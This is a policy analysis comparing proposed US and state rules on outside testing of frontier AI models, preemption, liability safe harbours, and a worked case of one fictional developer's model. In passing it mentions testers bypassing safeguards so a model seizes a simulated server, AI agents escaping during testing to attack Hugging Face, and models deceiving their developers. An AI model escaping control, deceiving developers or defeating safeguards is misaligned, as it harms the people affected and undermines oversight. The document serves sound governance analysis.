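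Both exceptions are understandable, since not all minor updates need outside testing and good evaluators are scarce. But Larkfield would be the first to judge whether each exception applied. It could publish a call for evaluators with a low fee and a tight schedule, receive no suitable applications, note the uncertainty and release the model. The Commission might later challenge how hard Larkfield had looked, but a US regulator bound by an equivalence clause could not, because the Commission would be responsible for judging Larkfield's compliance with the code.

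The United States would also give up access to information. Signatories send their detailed reports to the Commission's AI Office. They need to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risk, so American officials might never see the finding about the virus. The evaluators also would not have American classified information.

The code supports duties that apply to models on the EU market, so a company could launch a model only in America and remain a signatory in good standing without having that model evaluated. If the EU later weakened the code, an American law that accepted "the code" would weaken too, unless Congress had specified a version.

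A US law could still avoid duplicate work by accepting the evaluation rather than the signature. Larkfield would file the evaluator's full report with CAISI before releasing the model in the US. The report would count if it covered the same model, the risks listed in the US statute and a version without safeguards. CAISI could then test only what the report did not cover, such as the classified questions. If Larkfield had used one of the exceptions in Europe, it would have no report to file and would need an American test.

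### Two years between the old duty and the new one

Suppose a state requires an outside evaluation of every frontier model before release, which none of the three existing state laws does. On 1 July 2027, Congress enacts a federal testing law that preempts the state law immediately. Federal testing is not due to begin until 1 July 2029, because CAISI needs time to hire staff and write its methods.

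Larkfield releases a new model every four months, starting in September 2027. It releases six before federal testing begins, and no law requires anyone outside the company to test them. If CAISI starts a year late, Larkfield releases three more before testing begins.

Now change only the date on which the state duty ends:

| When the state duty ends | Untested models if CAISI starts on time | Untested models if CAISI starts a year late |
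|---|---|---|
| On enactment | 6 | 9 |
| On a fixed date two years later | 0 | 3 |
| For each model, once CAISI has finished testing it | 0 | 0 |

The FRONTIER Act has a shorter gap of this kind. Its preemption clause has no delayed start, but large developers get up to a year after enactment to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. If it became law on 1 March 2027 and displaced existing state laws, California's duty to publish a framework, in force since January 2026, would end that day, and the federal replacement might not apply until March 2028. Illinois's audit requirement, which starts in January 2028, would never take effect.

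A fixed later date for preemption is easy to plan around and solves the problem if CAISI is punctual, but tying preemption to finished tests works even if CAISI is late. The clause could read: "No state may require external testing of a model for a catastrophic risk once the federal tester has completed an evaluation of that model for that risk and reported its findings."

The words "for that risk" matter because federal testing may start with a single subject. In July, Lehane described the administration's planned framework as testing "on cyber". Under this clause, a federal hacking test would replace a state's hacking test but not its virology test, which covers the area where Larkfield's model is dangerous. The statute should also require a completed evaluation to last a minimum period and include access to the version without safeguards. Otherwise, a rushed two-day test at CAISI could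 replace a proper four-week test elsewhere.

The clause would also limit the damage from OpenAI's deadline default. If CAISI ran out of time, federal law would let Larkfield release the model, but the state duty would still apply. Larkfield would then want CAISI to finish, and might support giving it enough money to do so.

Developers could fairly object that they wouldn't know until late whether they also needed a state test. A bill could reduce this uncertainty by letting one evaluator's work satisfy every state until the federal tester takes over. It could also use a simpler trigger. State testing duties would stop for all models once an official outside the Commerce Department confirmed that CAISI had completed, say, ten full evaluations on time. Developers would find that easier to plan for, but if CAISI later fell behind, some models would go untested until the official withdrew the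 confirmation.

With either trigger, Congress should suspend the state duties rather than abolish them. If federal funding collapsed, a suspended duty could resume without a new vote in the state legislature. The state would need evaluators and someone to supervise them, but might have let them go during the suspension, so the bill should give states notice before a suspension ends and some federal money to keep a small staff.

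## Whether passing a test protects the developer from lawsuits

Suppose an evaluator spends four weeks with Larkfield's unfiltered model, misses the virus instructions and passes the model. A year later someone uses the model to grow the virus, and the families of those who die sue Larkfield. They would probably argue negligence, meaning that Larkfield failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the deaths. Under a liability safe harbour, passing the test would protect Larkfield from some or all of these lawsuits.

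Most other terms in a testing bill affect whether a test has consequences for the developer, but a safe harbour reduces a risk the developer already faces without any testing law, that of being sued. A legislature that combined an easy test with generous protection could leave Larkfield with less reason to be careful than if it had passed no law.

### Four degrees of protection

Full immunity protects the developer most. Once Larkfield meets the conditions, a court can't hold it liable, even if the families could prove that the company was careless.

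With an affirmative defence, Larkfield can also defeat the claim outright, but it has to prove certain facts, and its protection depends on how hard those facts are to prove. Proving that it took reasonable care would be hard, but if it only has to produce a valid certificate, the defence is nearly as good as immunity.

Under a rebuttable presumption of due care, the court assumes that Larkfield was careful until the families produce evidence that it wasn't. Claimants in a negligence case normally have to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption's value to Larkfield depends on how much evidence the families need to overcome it. Much of that evidence would be in Larkfield's internal test results and messages, which the families may not get until the case is well under way.

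Under the mildest rule, compliance is only evidence. Larkfield can tell the jury that its model passed, the families can point out what the test missed, and the jury decides how much weight to give the pass.

### Ball's bargain

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposed that the government authorise private bodies to check whether AI developers meet a "heightened standard of care". Developers that chose to take part would get protection from tort claims (civil claims for wrongs such as negligence) over customers' misuse of their models.

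This protection would cover the families' case, because the person who grew the virus was misusing Larkfield's model. If one of Larkfield's own agents escaped during a test and shut down a hospital, no customer would have misused anything, so the hospital could apparently still sue. A drafter who adopts Ball's idea should keep the protection limited to customer misuse, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested at OpenAI, not used by a customer.

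Ball limits the protection to tort claims because the scheme is mainly about physical harm and loss of property. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply in full. If legislators wanted the private bodies to check for algorithmic bias, he would extend the protection to claims about bias. The principle that protection should cover only what was tested is useful even to someone who dislikes the rest of the plan. Under it, passing a hacking test would not protect a developer from a lawsuit over a biological virus.

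Ball also proposes that the private bodies oversee companies rather than individual models, because developers change their models almost weekly. The review would then include internal models and security practices. But if the legal protection also applied to the whole company, it could cover a model that nobody outside the company had tested.

The proposal would let several private bodies compete on cost, methods and technical standards, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. They would also compete with "the status quo", because a developer that disliked all of them could stay out and face ordinary lawsuits. The government would offer developers legal protection in return for volunteering.

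A testing mandate doesn't need a safe harbour to persuade developers to take part, because they have no choice. Adding one has to be justified on other grounds, such as predictability and candour. A company that has done everything the law requires may reasonably want to know what liability it still faces. Larkfield might also tell a tester more about its worries if it didn't expect to see the tester's notes in court. Both are reasons for some protection, but neither requires immunity.

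### How California's SB 813 lost its protection

SB 813 began as a bill much like Ball's proposal, but it now only sets up a system for designating expert auditors. The organisation Fathom sponsored the bill and hoped to become one of the certifying bodies. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, though he writes that his paper gives only his own views. When Sen. McNerney introduced the bill, his office said that the safety standards would be voluntary, but that developers who earned certification would be eligible for certain legal protections.

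Under the 26 March 2025 version of California's SB 813, the attorney general would designate the certifying bodies. A certificate valid at the time of the injury would be an affirmative defence to any claim for personal injury or property damage, except a claim of intentional misconduct. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, called this "near total immunity".

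The committee gave an example in which a company buys a certified AI application for its self-driving cars. The company notices serious safety problems but sends the cars out anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. On the committee's reading, the pedestrian's family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. This goes well beyond Ball's bargain because it also protects the careless customer.

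The committee also expected the exception for intentional misconduct to discourage companies from investigating, because a company that found a danger and carried on might lose its protection, while one that had never looked would keep it. Three advocacy groups added that a developer could still use the defence after the certifying body had begun to withdraw its certificate. The attorney general could stop a body from issuing certificates if a model it had certified caused significant harm, but this wouldn't compensate the people harmed.

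A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill, arguing that AI changes too fast for traditional agencies and that independent experts could keep safety standards up to date. That is a good argument for independent standards, but it doesn't explain why a certificate should defeat a lawsuit.

The industry's trade groups were not won over by the protection the bill offered. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that terms such as "heightened care" had no objective criteria, and TechNet, a technology trade group, wanted the state to use established standards bodies. The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, pointed out that courts can already consider whether a company followed sound safety standards. These lawyers have an interest in keeping lawsuits possible, but they describe ordinary negligence law correctly.

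McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that would protect only developers. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the resulting 1 May version, under which a claimant could overcome the presumption by introducing "admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption". On a plain reading, one credible internal email showing that Larkfield had ignored a warning might be enough. The families would have needed such evidence anyway, so this presumption might have changed few cases. If the bill had required "clear and convincing" evidence, the presumption would still have been rebuttable but much stronger, so a legislator needs to read how a claimant can rebut a presumption before deciding how generous it is.

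By January 2026, the presumption was gone from the bill summary in GovBuddy's copy of a Senate floor analysis. TechNet still opposed the bill, now complaining in part that the verification scheme "lacks clear incentives".

In July McNerney accepted an amendment that treated compliance as evidence. Under the text in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an audit of a model to a published standard would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Failure to meet a standard would not by itself make anyone liable. The Consumer Attorneys had said courts already do something close to this. The legislature changed the bill again before the governor signed it, so anyone relying on this clause should check that it is in the signed law.

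### The RISE Act

Some bills would give developers legal protection without requiring outside examination. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced one such federal bill, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), or RISE Act, in June 2025. It would make a developer immune from civil liability for an AI product's errors when a licensed professional uses the product to serve a client.

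Under the bill, if a doctor asked an AI system for a dose and it gave a wrong one that hurt the patient, the patient could sue the doctor but not the developer. It wouldn't protect Larkfield from the families' claims, because the person who grew the virus wasn't a professional serving a client.

To qualify, a developer must publish two documents before deployment. The model card describes the product, including the sources of its training data, how the developer evaluated it and its limits. The model specification contains the standing instructions that shape the product's behaviour. The developer must also explain to professionals how the product can fail and what it is suitable for. Nobody outside the company has to test the product or verify the documents.

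The immunity doesn't cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, and it doesn't block state-law claims of fraud or knowing misrepresentation. The developer must also update its documents within 30 days of deploying a new version or discovering a new and material way in which the product fails. It loses the immunity if missing this deadline causes harm. For failures, the 30 days start only when the developer discovers the problem, so a company that doesn't look for problems has less to update. A drafter could reduce that advantage by starting the period when the developer knew or should have known of the problem.

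The bill's rule on redactions to the model specification is worth copying into a testing law. A developer may remove only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must publish a written justification with each removal. Under that rule, Larkfield couldn't withhold a safety finding by calling it proprietary.

Senator Lummis said the RISE Act "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI" (*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, Sen. Lummis's office, 2025), which is accurate given the bill's exceptions. The bill has attracted little visible support. In April 2026, the American Institute of Physics's bill tracker, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), still listed no co-sponsors and no action after the bill's introduction.

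### Illinois SB 3444

Senator Bill Cunningham's February 2026 bill, SB 3444, would have covered claims like those of Larkfield's victims. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or $100 million of computing. Under its text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), such a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly.

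A critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It has to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

Under these definitions, if Larkfield's model helped someone kill 40 people and property damage stayed below $1 billion, the families could sue for negligence as usual. If it helped kill 400, they would have to prove at least recklessness, which usually means that Larkfield knew about a serious risk and disregarded it. The bill would therefore weaken the threat of lawsuits for the disasters that frontier testing is meant to prevent. A supporter might answer that a claim over 400 deaths could bankrupt a company for an honest mistake.

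The developer can get this protection by publishing a safety protocol, following it until the model's release, and publishing a report with the model that summarises the developer's own assessments. The protocol must describe "whether and how" the developer will use third parties, so Larkfield could write that it won't use any. Larkfield could also skip the protocol and the report for a new model if it didn't reasonably foresee any material difference from one it had evaluated before.

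The bill also treats a developer with a suitable protocol as compliant if it accepts the safety requirements of the EU's code of practice or makes an agreement that lets a federal agency study and evaluate its models. OpenAI had asked California for a similar arrangement in 2025, but that would have exempted developers from state paperwork, while the Illinois bill would protect them from lawsuits over mass deaths.

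Neither route depends on the result of a test. Larkfield's agreement with CAISI would still count even if CAISI found the virus instructions. The families could use that finding to argue that Larkfield was reckless, but only if they could obtain it. The agreement must allow the government to release information about evaluations of released models, but the government has no obligation to do so.

The shortcut is also badly worded, because a developer that uses it counts as having complied with the whole subsection on liability, which also contains the exception for reckless and intentional harm. Larkfield might therefore argue that the agreement protects it even if it was reckless. A court would probably reject this argument because avoiding recklessness is a separate condition of the protection, but a drafter who copies the clause should state that the exception still applies.

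Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That overstates the protection, since the bill would still allow claims over smaller harms and reckless conduct.

The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). In July the governor signed the separate Illinois bill that requires yearly compliance audits, as JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reported.

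| Bill and version | What the developer must do | Protection | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | Hold a private body's certificate for the model or application when the injury happens | Affirmative defence to claims for injury and property damage | Intentional misconduct |
| SB 813, May 2025 | The same | Presumption that the developer took reasonable care | Contrary evidence that the court accepts |
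| SB 813, July 2026 amendment | Have an audit done to a published standard | The audit is relevant evidence | None needed, since a court may give it little weight |
| RISE Act, June 2025 | Publish and update documents about the product | Immunity for errors in professional use | Recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud, knowing misrepresentation, harm from a late update |
| SB 3444, February 2026 | Publish and follow a protocol and publish a report, or use the shortcut | No liability for critical harms | Intentional or reckless harm |

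### What the developers would accept

By June 2026, OpenAI's blueprint took a more cautious position than SB 3444. OpenAI opposed "blanket safe harbors" and wanted liability law to keep developers accountable when their models cause severe harm.

The word "blanket" excludes a law under which a developer could never be liable, but it may not exclude narrower protection, such as a presumption of due care or an immunity with conditions and exceptions. OpenAI could say that SB 3444 was never blanket protection, because reckless developers would remain liable. That argument would be hard to reconcile with preserving accountability for severe harms, unless "accountability" means fines rather than compensation. A legislator could ask OpenAI whether it would still support SB 3444.

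Anthropic would give developers much less protection. In its Framework, it writes that compliance with a federal regime should not itself confer "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. That rules out every form of protection in the bills above except the treatment of compliance as evidence. Larkfield could still tell a jury that it had passed a federal test, but the jury could decide that the test was too easy. Anthropic would also keep federal law from displacing state claims for damages, since such preemption could defeat the families' lawsuit even without a safe harbour.

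The position fits Anthropic's 2024 argument that the threat of liability after a catastrophe would motivate companies to find good precautions. Asking for immunity now would be inconsistent with that argument.

The published lists of SB 813's supporters and opponents from 2025 and 2026 don't name Google, Meta or Microsoft. Trade groups wrote for the industry, but their letters don't commit individual members. The three companies would probably answer vaguely if asked whether they favour "a safe harbour". A more useful question is which of the four degrees of protection each would require before supporting a testing bill, and what a model would have to pass to earn it.

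### What a presumption does to a $3 million fix

As an example with invented figures, suppose there is a 1% chance that someone will use Larkfield's model to cause $1 billion in harm, and that claimants would then have a 50% chance of winning the full amount. Larkfield's expected cost from lawsuits is 1% × 50% × $1 billion, or $5 million.

Larkfield can remove the risk completely by spending $3 million on better filters and further training, which is less than the $5 million it expects to lose otherwise.

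If a certificate gives Larkfield a presumption of due care, and this cuts the claimants' chance of winning to 20%, the expected cost of lawsuits falls to $2 million. A company that cared only about money would then keep the $3 million and leave the risk in place, though the public would still face an expected $10 million in harm.

| If Larkfield doesn't make the fix | Claimants' chance of winning (assumed) | Expected cost of lawsuits | Does a $3 million fix pay? |
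|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 50% | $5 million | Yes |
| Compliance as evidence | 45% | $4.5 million | Yes |
| Presumption of due care | 20% | $2 million | No |
| Immunity | 0% | Nothing | No |

The fix is no longer worth its cost once the claimants' chance of winning falls below 30%, so a weak presumption might not change Larkfield's decision. Legal fees and damage to its reputation would also give it reasons to make the fix. If Larkfield were worth only $600 million, however, it couldn't pay $1 billion. Its expected loss without any protection would be $3 million, and the fix would only just break even. Lawsuits alone therefore don't always put enough pressure on developers, which is one reason to want a testing law as well.

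### When the certifier requires the fix

A defender of safe harbours can reply that Larkfield would have to fix the model to get the certificate. If so, the risk disappears, and the presumption does no harm because nobody will sue over this virus.

In the best case for Ball's bargain, certification removes a danger that the threat of lawsuits would have left in place. Suppose the fix costs $6 million. Without protection, Larkfield wouldn't make it, because it expects lawsuits over the virus to cost only $5 million. But Larkfield also expects to pay $4 million over unrelated risks, and the presumption would reduce that to $1.6 million. Its total expected loss is therefore $9 million without a certificate and $7.6 million with one, including the fix. As long as certification itself costs less than $1.4 million, Larkfield would choose to make the fix and be certified.

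But this depends on the certifier finding the danger. An evaluator with five days and a filtered model would probably miss the virus instructions and so wouldn't ask for a fix. Larkfield would then have the presumption while the risk remained. The certifier must also be willing to refuse a certificate, and Larkfield must not be able to get one from a more lenient competitor. The Judiciary Committee feared that certifying bodies competing for clients under SB 813 would lower their standards.

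New dangers can also appear after certification. If a researcher publishes a way around Larkfield's filters in March, a certificate from January shouldn't protect the company in a lawsuit over an attack in June. SB 813 would have required certifying bodies to plan for such cases, including by specifying which updates required a new certificate, but a developer would have kept its protection until its certifying body acted.

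The reply doesn't work for the RISE Act or SB 3444, because a developer can qualify for either bill's protection even if no outsider can demand a fix. It wouldn't work for a compliance audit either, unless Larkfield's own safety framework already required the fix.

A legislature that still wants to offer a presumption could limit it to the risk and model version the tester examined, and require a satisfactory result from a test without safeguards. Larkfield would lose the presumption once it knew, or should have known, about a serious danger the test had missed. The families could then overcome the presumption by showing that Larkfield had read the researcher's method in March and done nothing by June.

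## One model taken through five sets of rules

A bill's terms on testers, deadlines, publication and liability all apply to a model at once, so one way to compare the proposals is to apply each one to the same model and test result.

### The finding on day 20

In 2028 Larkfield finishes another model, which is poor at biology but good at hacking. It plans to release the model to the public on day 30 and gives an outside tester access on day 0. By day 20 the tester has written prompts that get past the safeguards. In 3 of 10 runs on a simulated company network, the model then completes an attack and takes over the main server. The tester concludes that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe.

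Larkfield disagrees and wants to release the model unchanged, because the simulated network had no security staff watching it and few criminals could write those prompts. It can also fairly object that ten runs is a small sample. At the usual 95% confidence level, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

Each set of rules applies on its own. The case assumes that Congress has enacted OpenAI's or Anthropic's text as written, that CAISI is ready to test, and that Larkfield is large enough for every rule to cover it. The tester is the one the rules provide for or, if they provide for none, a firm that Larkfield hired voluntarily.

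This comparison omits the White House's voluntary review framework, which would otherwise belong here, because its text is unpublished and no case can be checked against it. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still asking President Trump to release it.

### OpenAI's blueprint

Larkfield can't skip the test, because OpenAI's blueprint would require a CAISI evaluation before public release. It doesn't specify when a developer must hand over its model, and it leaves the length of the evaluation to Congress. Suppose Congress chose 30 days.

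CAISI's job includes assessing "the effectiveness of associated safeguards", so it clearly covers getting past them. CAISI might recommend a new filter that recognises the tester's prompts, and Larkfield could decline to add it. Larkfield would have to publish the findings and its response, but the blueprint sets no date, so Larkfield could wait until after the launch.

If a regulator tried to penalise Larkfield for inadequate safeguards, the company could argue that three successes against an unguarded network don't amount to a "severe risk". Khan points out that the blueprint never defines that term.

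Larkfield can therefore lawfully release the model on day 30 if CAISI has finished its evaluation. If Congress had allowed 45 days and CAISI wanted to use them for more runs, Larkfield would have to wait, because on day 30 the evaluation would be unfinished and the deadline would not have passed. CAISI could then delay the release by two weeks by continuing to test, even though it has no power to block it.

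### Anthropic's Framework, with court enforcement

Anthropic doesn't tie the evaluator's work to a release, so the test happens by day 20 only if Larkfield's regular engagement of an evaluator covers this model in time. Even if it does, the evaluator has no deadline for publishing its required review of Larkfield's latest risk report and no duty to alert the government agency first, so on day 20 the evaluator and Larkfield may be the only ones who know about the attack.

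The agency and the public could learn of it on day 30. If the new model is materially more capable than Larkfield's earlier ones, the company must publish a system card on release, summarizing "testing methodologies and results". The Framework doesn't specify whether that includes an outsider's results. But a card that reported only Larkfield's own, more reassuring results might breach the ban on "materially misleading" statements.

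The agency would struggle to go to court before the launch. The best-fitting violation is a finding that the developer's models "as deployed" pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, "even taking active safeguards into account". The tester got past working safeguards, so its finding can account for them. But Larkfield hasn't deployed the model on day 20, so on the most natural reading it hasn't committed a violation yet.

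Larkfield can release the model on day 30 unless a court has already imposed a ban because of an earlier Larkfield model. Once the model is out, the agency can sue for a fine, a ban on Larkfield's next model or, in an extreme case, limits on the released model.

Khan describes Anthropic's proposal as a regime in which the government can "block or reverse deployments that fail". A legislature could build such a regime from Anthropic's options, but the combination used here wouldn't block this deployment.

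### Hassabis's two phases

In the voluntary phase of Hassabis's plan, laboratories would share models "up to 30 days before release". Day 0 is therefore the earliest sharing date under the plan, and Larkfield could have waited until day 25 or not shared the model at all.

If the test does happen, the standards body learns the result, along with any federal agencies and National Laboratories that took part. The essay doesn't mention publication. It expects laboratories to work with the body on "critical post-release vulnerabilities", but that work starts after release, so Larkfield may launch on day 30 and discuss the filter afterwards.

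In the mandatory phase, the model has to pass before anyone can deploy it in the US market. The essay doesn't set a pass mark. If three successes in ten counts as a fail, Larkfield can't lawfully release the model in the United States on day 30, though it could release it in Canada. The essay doesn't provide for a retest or specify a penalty for releasing the model anyway.

### Illinois SB 315

The case is set in 2028 because the Illinois safety framework duty and audit duty both begin that January, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

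The Act's text, from the Illinois General Assembly, requires a compliance audit but not the test. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), nonetheless lists Illinois as having made third-party evaluation a "hard obligation".

Before or at release, Larkfield must publish a transparency report that summarises the results of risk assessments made under its own safety framework. If the outside test was one of these assessments, the public gets a summary of the result by day 30. If Larkfield commissioned the test separately, it may have to disclose little more than that an outside firm was involved.

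State officials get no early warning either way. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but a simulated attack doesn't meet the definition, which requires actual harm or a model deceiving its developer outside a test designed to make it do so.

Larkfield might even claim that the result is irrelevant to the Act because a criminal would have to steer the model. A cyberattack counts towards "catastrophic risk" only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The tester would answer that in its three successful runs nobody steered the model after the first prompts.

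Release is lawful unless Larkfield's own framework forbids it. If Larkfield had promised not to release any model that completes a network attack in more than 20% of runs with its safeguards bypassed, breaking that promise could cost it up to $1 million for a first violation. The Act would still give the attorney general no power to stop the launch.

Larkfield could also weaken the promise on day 29. It would have 30 days to publish the change, so the public might first read about it on day 59, almost a month after release. The attorney general could argue that Larkfield was still bound by the framework on its website. The Act doesn't specify which version applies until the change is published.

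### The White House Accord

Suppose Larkfield has signed the accord, which sets no date for the outside assessment. The evaluator reports to a committee of Larkfield's board, which must ensure that "any issues identified are remediated", in the wording The Western Journal reproduced.

On paper, that goes further than OpenAI's blueprint, which lets a developer publish its disagreement and leave the model unchanged. But the directors have no deadline for fixing the problem, and they can accept Larkfield's view that the filters work as intended. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The accord isn't a law, so it can't make the release unlawful.

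| Rules | Would the test have happened by day 20? | Who learns the result? | What must Larkfield do? | Is release on day 30 lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Required before public release; **no date specified** | CAISI and Larkfield; later the public, **no date specified** | Have appropriate safeguards; publish the findings and its response | Yes, if CAISI has finished or its deadline has passed |
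| Anthropic's Framework, court enforcement | Only if the regular engagement covers the model in time; **no link to release specified** | The evaluator and Larkfield; the agency and public through the system card or the evaluator's review, **no date specified for the review** | Publish a system card; make no misleading statements | Yes, unless a court has already imposed a ban; a fine may follow |
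| Hassabis, voluntary phase | Only if Larkfield shares the model | The standards body and its government partners; **publication not specified** | Nothing binding before release | Yes |
| Hassabis, mandatory phase | Required before US release; **no date specified** | As in the voluntary phase | Pass; **retest and appeal not specified** | Not in the US if the result is a fail; **pass mark not specified** |
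| Illinois SB 315 | Not required | The tester and Larkfield; the public at release, if the test was part of the framework | Follow its own framework; publish a transparency report | Yes, unless its own framework forbids it |
| White House Accord | **No date specified** | A committee of Larkfield's board; **government and public not specified** | Fix any "issues"; **no deadline specified** | Yes |

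### One change at a time

Suppose a legislator changes only one condition in OpenAI's or Anthropic's text. The tester still has its result on day 20, and Larkfield still wants to release the unchanged model on day 30.

| The one change | Effect in OpenAI's blueprint | Effect in Anthropic's Framework |
|---|---|---|
| The developer must wait if the tester is late | None, since CAISI has finished | None, since the evaluator has finished |
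| The government can block by its own order | **Stops the release** | None on day 30; quicker action afterwards |
| Redaction | If CAISI publishes its own report before release, the public is warned; release stays lawful | If Larkfield may cut "proprietary information", the agency may learn later; release stays lawful |
| Choice of tester | If Larkfield picks a private firm instead of CAISI, there may be no finding; release stays lawful | If the agency assigns the evaluator, a finding is more likely in other cases; release stays lawful |
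| Federal law displaces state law sooner or later | None, unless a state rule would have stopped the release | The same |
| A test gives the developer legal protection | Release stays lawful and becomes less costly | The same |

Only the power to block would stop the release by itself, and only if added to OpenAI's text, even though Anthropic supports such a power and OpenAI opposes it. That text already requires a government test before release, so adding a veto is enough. Under Anthropic's text, the agency might not learn of the problem until the launch. Even if the agency could act without a court, its power would depend on a violation by models "as deployed", and its ordinary ban would apply to later models.

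Changes to redaction and choice of tester can affect a release without making it unlawful. If customers read on day 25 that the model took over a server in 3 of 10 runs, some may cancel, and Larkfield may decide to add the filter. The choice of tester can prevent the finding, because a firm that never tried to bypass the safeguards would not have seen the model take over the server.

The date of preemption has no effect on an ordinary version of this case because no state requires an outside test before release. According to CSIS, California legislators amended SB 53 in July 2025 to require an outside evaluator and then removed the requirement, and New York dropped a similar one from its RAISE Act. The date would matter if Larkfield had made the 20% promise, because breaking it would no longer carry a state penalty once federal law displaced the Illinois Act, though a federal penalty might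 replace it.

### Changes that matter only in combination

The deadline default had no effect in the table because the tester finished on time. Suppose instead that CAISI treats its day-20 result as preliminary and needs 40 more runs. Those runs confirm the danger, but they finish on day 44 and the deadline is still day 30.

| | If CAISI is late, Larkfield may release | If CAISI is late, Larkfield must wait |
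|---|---|---|
| CAISI can only advise | Unchanged model released on day 30 | Unchanged model released on day 44 |
| CAISI can block | Unchanged model released on day 30 | No release until Larkfield fixes the safeguards |

In this version, neither change is enough on its own. If CAISI can block the release but loses that power at the deadline, it has to decide based on ten runs or allow the release. If Larkfield must wait but CAISI can only advise, the public gets the same model two weeks later.

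The American AI Security Act, a bill now in Congress that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it if the government missed its deadline.

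If the agency received Larkfield's model on day 0 and got the extension, it would have until day 60, so it could finish testing on day 44 and insist on the new filter. Without the extension, Larkfield could release the unchanged model after the 30 days. A legislator judging the bill should therefore check who grants the extension and on what grounds, because in this case that matters as much as the power to set conditions.

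Anthropic's text would need several changes, all made together, to stop the release. The evaluator would have to tell the agency about the finding at once. The violation and the ban would both have to cover the model that the developer is about to release. Someone would also need the power to impose the ban within ten days. A judge could do this if the law allowed the fast-tracked lawsuits or provisional orders that Anthropic suggests for imminent catastrophic risks. Letting the agency act alone would save time, but without the other changes the agency would have nothing to act on before day 30.

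Redaction and a safe harbour also reinforce each other. Suppose a criminal uses Larkfield's model a year later to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues. If undergoing a CAISI evaluation gives Larkfield a presumption of due care, but the full findings are public, the hospital can use the day-20 result to rebut the presumption. If the findings are secret but Larkfield has no presumption, the hospital has to prove carelessness in the usual way and may get the report during the lawsuit. If Larkfield has both protections, the hospital must rebut the presumption without having seen the report. It might still obtain the report, but some claimants would give up first.

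The preemption date would matter if a state required an outside test and Congress overrode that law before CAISI was ready. Day 20 would then pass without a finding, and Larkfield could release the model on day 30.

### If the tester is wrong

Suppose the tester accidentally left an administrator's password in a file on the simulated network. In the three successful runs, the model found the file and logged in. When the tester removes the password and repeats the ten runs, every attack fails.

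A false alarm here would more plausibly come from a faulty test than from bad luck, because a model with a true success rate of 5% would succeed three or more times in ten runs only about 1% of the time. But ten failures don't prove that a model is harmless, since a model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten runs about a third of the time. The tester would have good reason to ask for more runs before withdrawing its finding.

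The mistake does Larkfield relatively little harm under OpenAI's unmodified blueprint. The company releases the model on day 30 and publishes the finding with an explanation of what went wrong, though some customers may remember only the finding. Under Anthropic's Framework with court enforcement, the agency has to persuade a judge, and Larkfield can show the judge the password file. The model stays on sale during the case unless the court grants a provisional restriction.

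With a veto, the cost depends on how quickly Larkfield can have the model retested. Suppose the model would earn $2 million a day. If the law requires the tester to rerun a disputed test within two weeks, Larkfield gets the result on day 34 and launches four days late, at a cost of $8 million. If it has to wait for the next version of the test, which Hassabis suggests might come quarterly, the result could arrive on day 90. Larkfield would then launch 60 days late, at a cost of $120 million, although it would earn some of that money later. Companies that wanted to use the model to find flaws in their own networks would also wait two months, even though the model was safe.

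A right to a rerun would do the public little harm if the tester had been right. Larkfield would have reason to dispute every bad result, so a bill should limit it to one rerun per finding and keep the model off the market until the rerun is done. If the rerun on the repaired network gave the same result on day 34, the veto would still apply, and no customer would have used the model.
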